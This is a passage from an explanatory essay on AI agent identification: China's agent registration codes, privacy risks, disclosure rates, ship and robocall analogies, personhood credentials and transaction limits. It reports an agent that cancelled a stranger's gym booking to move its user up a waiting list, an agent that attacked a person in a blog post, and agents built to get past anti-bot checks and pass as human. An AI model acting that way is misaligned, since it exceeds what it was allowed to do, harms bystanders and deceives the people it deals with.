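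These rules cover people and don't mention agents. Policy on agents is newer and mostly not binding. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The provisions on identity are tentative. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, officials are to "explore" platforms for registering agents and ways to make agents' behaviour traceable in important settings. The provisions for sensitive industries are firmer. Regulators are to decide what agents may be used for in those industries, and can require filing, testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely mostly on companies' own assessments.

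A set of national standards, GB/Z 185-2026, followed in June. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"* (2026) explains that every agent receives a unique, traceable code, which a registration provider can suspend or revoke, and that agents must verify each other before they interact. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* describes the standards as "guiding technical documents", so companies can presumably ignore them. Even so, more than 2,000 agents in key industries had codes by July, according to *Identity Cards for AI*, a state television report by Wang and Xia (2026).

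The pressure to register may grow. The Standardization Administration of China's *Notice on Plans for 29 Mandatory National Standards* (2026) includes plans for a compulsory standard on the basic security of agent applications. A state-backed payments association has introduced a "know your agent" mechanism for purchases that agents make, according to Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026). He and colleagues wrote in July that no legislation required anyone to link an agent through their system, but that the practical pressure to do so would depend on how many services demanded proof.

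Their split design also has competitors. Xiamen Daily's *Xiamen Trusted Agent Interconnection Centre Begins Trial Operation* (2026) reports that a state research institute opened a second trial site for its own agent identity network in September, after one in Beijing. In October CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud launched a platform that issues agents with "digital passports" based on domain names and certificates, according to IT168's *Alibaba Cloud and CNNIC Launch China's First Trusted Infrastructure Platform for Agents* (2026). Neither article mentions separating the body that knows the person from the body that knows the agent. Nor does the ministry's account of the national standards, which describes one registration provider that verifies the agent, opens its account and issues its code. If companies choose the simplest system, the split design may protect few people's privacy.

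China is also building a more general system of digital identities that users manage themselves. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft *Provisions on Promoting the Mutual Recognition of Distributed Digital Identity* (2026) would have the police ministry verify individuals who chose to join. The draft listed people, organisations and industrial equipment among the entities that could register, but not AI agents. But it would let users issue credentials authorising someone else to handle business for them, which might suit an agent well. The authorities issued the final *Provisions on the Mutual Recognition of Distributed Digital Identity* (2026) in November.

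### Could agent identifiers become a surveillance system?

People tell agents about their illnesses, debts and relationships, often in more detail than they would tell a search engine. A government that could match every agent to its user and collect the logs would learn far more than it could from each person's browsing history. He et al. raise this objection to their own system, which they say a critic could call "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They also expect pressure to extend tracing from serious criminal cases to minor offences or civil disputes.

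Defenders of agent identifiers can reply that sealed records are no worse than a vehicle register. Drivers have had number plates for more than a century and rarely mind that the plates link to their owners. On paper, a register that only a court can open is stricter than American vehicle registers, since US law doesn't require a judge to approve each look-up.

The comparison with vehicle registration holds only for the register itself. Plate readers made vehicle registers much more powerful surveillance tools. Agents would face the equivalent from the start, because the websites they visit can log every request. The Chinese design requires websites to keep their proofs, and He et al. call the result a "subpoenable metadata corpus". An investigator who opened one sealed record could then ask each website's operator what that agent had done there.

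Using a different pseudonym at each website would make the reply more convincing. A court order would then identify the person behind only one pseudonym, which is closer to looking up a single license plate after an accident. The investigator would need another order to identify the same person on another site.

He and colleagues argue that a state-held register is defensible only where companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does, and where judges restrain the officials who open records. Their advice for places where judges don't is "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to say whether China passes this test. It probably doesn't, because China's courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and it is hard to imagine one refusing to give the police the name of a dissident whose agent had criticised the government.

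Countries with independent courts would instead have trouble tracing agents in other countries. According to the paper, they would probably refuse tracing requests from countries without such courts, and no agreements yet exist for recognising agents' identities across borders. A Lisbon hotel cheated by an agent from abroad might hold a valid proof that no authority would open for it. A country's courts can also lose their independence, and the records already collected would still exist.

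The law could exempt agents that can do little harm from carrying identifiers, much as it exempts bicycles from number plates. This would protect most personal use and be harder to exploit than exempting all personal agents. Requiring identifiers only from the agents of businesses and public bodies would also avoid most of the danger of exposing people, and institutions have more power than individuals and a weaker claim to privacy. But that rule would not cover MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, because a private individual ran it, and a company could evade the rule by sending out its agents under employees' names.

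### What stays exposed

All these methods hide Nina from the websites her agent visits or from the officials who keep the register, but not from the agent's provider. If she uses ChatGPT's cloud browser, her questions to the clinic, the recruiter and the landlord all pass through OpenAI's computers under one account, probably with her payment card attached. The Chinese design avoids a central host because it assumes agents run on their owners' devices or on rented servers, but a model company may still see what the agent is working on. Nina could run the model herself, which takes some skill and good hardware, or choose a provider that deletes its logs quickly.

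Deleting logs quickly conflicts with the duty to keep records. Providers could ease the conflict by encrypting old logs so that reading any one person's logs requires a second key-holder, or by keeping a record of the agent's actions and deleting the conversation that led to them. The record of actions would still show that her agent had contacted the clinic.

An agent's work can also reveal who its user is. An example from He and colleagues is an agent that books one household's appointments. They accept that no identity system can hide whose household it is. Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar limit when few people fit the description. "A verified resident of this village over the age of 90" might be one of two people, compared with millions for "a verified adult".

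Some people won't be able to get a credential. Face recognition fails more often for some demographic groups than for others, and anyone the Chinese identity service fails to recognise can't link an agent. If websites came to expect a credential, these people would lose access. They would then have the same reason as a fraudster to send an agent that passes for a person.

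## Agents that stay silent, and the pressure on people to prove they are human

An agent that passes for a person breaks any duty to declare itself, usually without anyone noticing. Honest providers label their agents, which some websites then block, while a fraudster's agent still looks like a customer. The duty can still be useful, since most laws are enforced against only some of the people who break them. But because silent agents look like people, any attempt to catch them also affects people.

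### How many agents declare themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven published a stable user-agent string and a range of IP addresses that a website could check. Six explicitly used a Chrome-like user-agent string and a residential or local IP address. Only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests. Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

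Staufer and colleagues read documents and didn't test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their developers wrote down. Developers of business products also tend to leave disclosure to the companies that deploy them. The figures predate August 2026, when the EU's disclosure duty began to apply, so they mostly reflect what companies did when no law required them to disclose.

The evidence since then is mixed. ChatGPT's newer cloud browser signs its requests, but Meta's Muse shopped on Amazon without identifying itself. Nobody knows what share of all agents declare themselves, because every count misses the agents that pass for people.

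### Models that anyone can download

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs, refuse requests and close accounts. It loses these powers when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a good enough computer can then run a private copy. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, note that some of these models come in desktop applications that need little technical skill, and that users of some open models can delete the watermarking code before running the program. A line of code that displays "I am an AI agent" would be just as easy to delete.

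Keeping the model private wouldn't fully solve this, because the software around the model sends the web requests. Developers had published that software for seven of the 30 agents in the index. Someone who runs it at home can pay for a model from a large provider and still choose what information the agent sends to websites. The provider might notice from the instructions that the agent is posing as a person, but it can't control the web requests.

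A law could make developers train their models to disclose that they are AI, and this would probably work for most users, who don't change the default settings. It wouldn't stop someone from retraining a downloaded model not to disclose, and developers can't recall copies already downloaded.

### Ships that don't broadcast

Shipping has had a similar problem for years. Many vessels carry AIS, a radio system that broadcasts their identity and position, much as ADS-B does for aircraft. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) compared 53 billion AIS positions with the vessels visible in satellite radar images of the world's busiest coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels didn't appear in the public tracking data, and neither did 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels.

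Most of the missing vessels may not have been breaking a rule, because countries require AIS for different sizes and types of vessel, and satellites receive the signal badly in some crowded waters. But Paolo and colleagues cite earlier research in which the largest cases of illegal fishing and forced labour involved fleets that mostly didn't use AIS.

The gaps also distorted comparisons between regions. Europe and Asia appeared to do about the same amount of industrial fishing based on the broadcasts alone, but in the radar images, 70% of the fishing vessels were in Asia. Statistics about declared AI agents could mislead in the same way, by making the companies that label their agents look responsible for most of the traffic and most of the trouble.

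Governments can punish vessels that switch off their tracking devices. Marine Industry News' *‘Dark fleet’ of industrial fishing undetectable by authorities* reports that in late 2023 Spain sanctioned 25 of its vessels for doing so repeatedly, with fines of up to 60,000 euros. A vessel that disappears from the map near Argentina and reappears two weeks later leaves a visible gap in its tracking record. There is no such evidence for an AI agent that has never declared itself, because it had no earlier signal to interrupt.

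The bigger difference is that websites have nothing as reliable as radar for finding agents. Radar can detect a large steel ship whether or not its crew cooperates, and the satellites detected more than 90% of vessels at least 50 metres long. A classifier trained on agents' behaviour can become less accurate when the task changes, and developers can teach an agent to move the pointer like a person.

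### Signed calls that are still robocalls

American phone companies already use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which is close to the signature system that engineers have proposed for agents. They have been deploying it for roughly five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026). The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains that the caller's phone company signs a short record containing the calling number and a grade from A to C for how much the company knows about its customer. The receiving company checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

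TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its software:

| Grade | What the signing company vouches for | Share that were robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who may use this number | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use this number | 3.8% |
| C | Neither; it only passed the call on | 7.8% |
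| All calls | | 3.2% |

An A-graded call was half as likely to be a robocall as the average call, so the top grade carries some information. But only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, and the ten companies that sign the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. An earlier figure in the FCC notice, also based on TransNexus data, was 89.4%.

They can do this because each company grades its own customers. One firm complained to the FCC that phone companies earn more when they carry more calls. This gives a careless company a reason to vouch for anyone who pays. AI providers would have the same conflict of interest if websites relied on them to vouch for their own users.

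The FCC's answer is partly to police phone companies more strictly. One analysis submitted to the FCC attributed 80% of the illegal calls examined to 25 carriers. The FCC also points out that about 10,900 phone companies are much easier to vet than 471 million phone connections. This approach is an encouraging precedent for agents, at least where a few large providers run most of them, but it helps less with people who run a downloaded model at home.

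### How a rule for machines becomes a check on people

In October 2025 the FCC acknowledged that a call's signature can show whether a number is fake but often doesn't reveal who is calling. In April 2026 it asked for comments on requiring phone companies to verify a customer's name, address and government ID before starting service. Companies would keep these records for four years after the customer left, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026).

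Liu and Quintin (2026), in *The FCC’s Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme*, argue that the FCC's plan would collect data on everyone who wants a phone number but would not stop unwanted calls. Sood (2026), in *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones*, reports that groups supporting survivors of domestic abuse fear it could cut some survivors off from safe phone service. By August, 16 groups had objected, according to Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining* (2026).

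Within a few years, a system that began by authenticating calls had led to a proposal to identify people. Some critics expect the same of any rule that requires AI agents, but not people, to declare themselves. To enforce such a rule, a website has to look for agents among the visitors who haven't declared themselves, nearly all of whom are people. Visitors it suspects can clear themselves only by proving that they are human, so people have to identify themselves in some way, which the rule was supposed to spare them.

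Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, 1% of them from silent agents, and its detector catches 95% of the agents but wrongly flags 2% of the people. It will stop 9,500 agents and 19,800 people, so about two-thirds of those asked to prove they are human will be people. If agents get better at imitating people, the shop must either let more agents through or challenge more of its customers.

This is a strong argument against promising that people will notice no difference, but a weaker one against the duty itself, because silent agents create the pressure with or without a law. Websites were asking people to decipher distorted letters long before anyone proposed that agents should declare themselves. A duty may help slightly, since it leaves websites fewer undeclared agents to look for. But it will make the pressure worse if websites block every declared agent, because more users will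 then choose agents that stay silent.

The argument also assumes that a website needs to catch silent agents everywhere. An airline can ignore them on its fares page as long as they don't slow the site down. It has a reason to check for agents only where they could do damage, and there it can often check the action instead.

### Proving "one person" without giving a name

If websites ask people to prove they are human, they should at least ask for as little information as possible. A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. Adler and colleagues base the idea on two limits of AI systems, which can't turn up in person or forge modern cryptography.

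The design has two requirements. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can connect what the person does on different websites, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records. A typical system would work like this:

1. Nina, the pharmacist, enrols with an issuer, which checks that she is a real person and hasn't enrolled before. She might go to an office or show a passport.
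2. Her phone stores the credential.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone sends a pseudonym for that site alone, with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a valid credential.
4. The forum checks whether it has seen that pseudonym before. If she already has an account, or the forum has banned her, it can refuse.
5. The credential expires after a while, and she has to renew it. This makes a stolen or sold credential less useful.

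The forum learns that Nina is one person, and the issuer doesn't learn that she joined.

Adler and colleagues oppose having a single issuer because it would have too much power over who can take part in online life. A government could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, while other issuers might rely on biometrics or on people vouching for each other. With five issuers, someone could get five credentials, but that is a small drawback given the extra choice. In the 2017 net-neutrality consultation, such a system would have cut the college student's 7.7 million comments to five.

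### Who has one, and who is left out

Systems that let people prove they are human are not yet widely deployed. The best known is World ID, which began as Worldcoin and uses a camera in a metal sphere to scan people's irises. About 12 million people had enrolled by May 2025, a small fraction of internet users. World ID has offered people cryptocurrency, a practice that Adler and colleagues warn can complicate an issuer's relationship with the people it enrols. Several governments have restricted its data collection. British Columbia has tried a government version called the Person Credential.

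The European Union's digital wallets, which member states are due to offer around the end of 2026, could reach far more people. But they aren't personhood credentials in the strict sense. They are mainly meant to prove facts such as a name or an age, and an issuer and a website could work together to recognise someone from the repeated signature that He and colleagues criticised.

Many people would struggle to get a credential from any issuer that relies on government documents. About 850 million people have no official ID, and refugees often lose theirs. Older people may find the process difficult, and someone who changes their name or citizenship could lose access for a time. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues recommend that websites use credentials for extra features and keep the basic service open to everyone.

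That may be hard to keep up. If most honest people show a credential, readers will start to wonder about anyone who doesn't. Adler and colleagues describe this effect for AI agents and mostly welcome it there, because it would give users with nothing to hide a reason to verify their agents. It is a problem for people, because although someone in Margaret McIntyre's position could post her criticism anonymously with a credential, readers might dismiss it as the work of a bot if she posted without one.

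### Does this rescue the asymmetry or reverse it?

A personhood credential appears to reverse the asymmetric norm, under which agents were supposed to identify themselves so that people would not have to. With the credential, people have to show that they are human, and an agent that says nothing is a visitor without a credential.

A personhood credential preserves most of what made the freedom to act unidentified valuable. People who show one have to prove they are human, but they can stay anonymous. Neither the school official in Westerville nor a court could have used one to find McIntyre. South Korea's real-name rule required far more from posters.

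The credential is much less useful for telling agents and people apart, because it proves only that a person enrolled. Nina can join a dating site with her credential and let an agent write every message. Someone who needs money can rent out their credential, just as workers today are paid a fraction of a cent per puzzle to solve puzzles for bots. Adler and colleagues expect businesses to rent out credentials if websites don't limit how often each one can be used.

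The credential is good at limiting numbers. A person who lends their account on Nina's forum to an agent has one misleading account rather than ten thousand. To repeat the fake comments of 2017, a company would have to find millions of people willing to lend their credentials, and each could lend theirs only once per consultation. It might recruit some of them with gift cards, but that would cost more than 50 cents a comment, and many more people would know about it.

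Personhood credentials mostly address the argument from numbers. They could make it unnecessary for agents to identify themselves in petitions, free trials and public consultations, where the question is how many people are taking part. They don't address the argument from deception, because a person who cares whether a human is writing to her still can't tell. They don't provide accountability either. A forum can ban the holder of a credential, but someone who wants to sue needs a name, and the credential is designed not to reveal one.

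### Limiting what anyone can do

Loosemore's "Know Your Agent" briefing advises organisations to plan for two futures at once, one in which agents declare themselves and one in which many are practically indistinguishable from customers. His proposed spending caps, confirmations, receipts and ways to undo an order protect organisations in the second future, because they limit what a click can do even when the website doesn't know who or what is clicking.

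He starts from the premise that a valid login proves only that someone controls the account. Most online services still treat it as proof that the customer made the request herself. If a bank drops that assumption, it can send a question to the customer's phone before it pays a new recipient, whether she, her agent or a thief made the request.

An agent that controls the browser can also click "yes, I'm sure", so a confirmation works only if it reaches the person through something the agent can't operate, such as a fingerprint check on a separate phone. The same is true of a receipt, because an agent that manages the customer's email may file the receipt before she sees it.

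These limits apply to people and agents alike, so nobody has to prove they are human. The drawback is that people who never use agents will also have to confirm large payments. Many banks already ask for that, and most customers seem to put up with it.

Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together, but he doesn't know whether the approach will suit benefits, health or housing. It might not, because a $50 cap makes sense on a payment card but has no obvious equivalent in an application for disability benefits, where a wrong answer may not cause harm until months later.

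### The harms that limits leave

An incident in Holistic AI's August newsletter (2026) shows the value of limits and where they fall short. An Australian man asked his agent to book a gym class, found himself fourth on the waiting list, and asked whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system let any member cancel anyone else's reservation, and it cancelled a stranger's. Nobody could undo the cancellation.

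The gym could have prevented this by letting members cancel only their own bookings, an ordinary check that would work equally well against a selfish human. But the gym hadn't thought of it, perhaps because few members would look for the flaw. Agents try many more things than people do, so they will find more flaws like this one. And a confirmation sent to the agent's user might not have protected the stranger, who wasn't part of the conversation.

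Limits on agents don't help with some harmful acts. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh published a single blog post, well within any blogging service's limits, and people who read it would remember it even if it were deleted. An agent that leaks someone's medical history does harm that nobody can undo. A spending cap doesn't help a lonely person who has spent months writing to an agent she believes is a man. Limits are also a poor defense against break-ins, because an intruder's purpose is to get around them. Victims of these harms still need disclosure, a way to find the operator, or both.

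Who can impose limits on agents also depends on where the agents operate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems that one organisation runs, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. A company can limit every agent on its own systems, and a marketplace can expel a seller whose agents misbehave. On the open internet, each website's operator protects only that site, and nobody is responsible for harm that builds up across thousands of sites.

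Large numbers of individually reasonable acts are the hardest case. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. In the cases he found, people, campaigns and professional representatives were using AI, and autonomous agents weren't yet overwhelming anyone with submissions. Each objection may have been valid, and the municipality presumably knew which homeowner had made it. Requiring the software to identify itself, or every homeowner to prove they were a real person, would still have left the municipality with five times as many objections to read.
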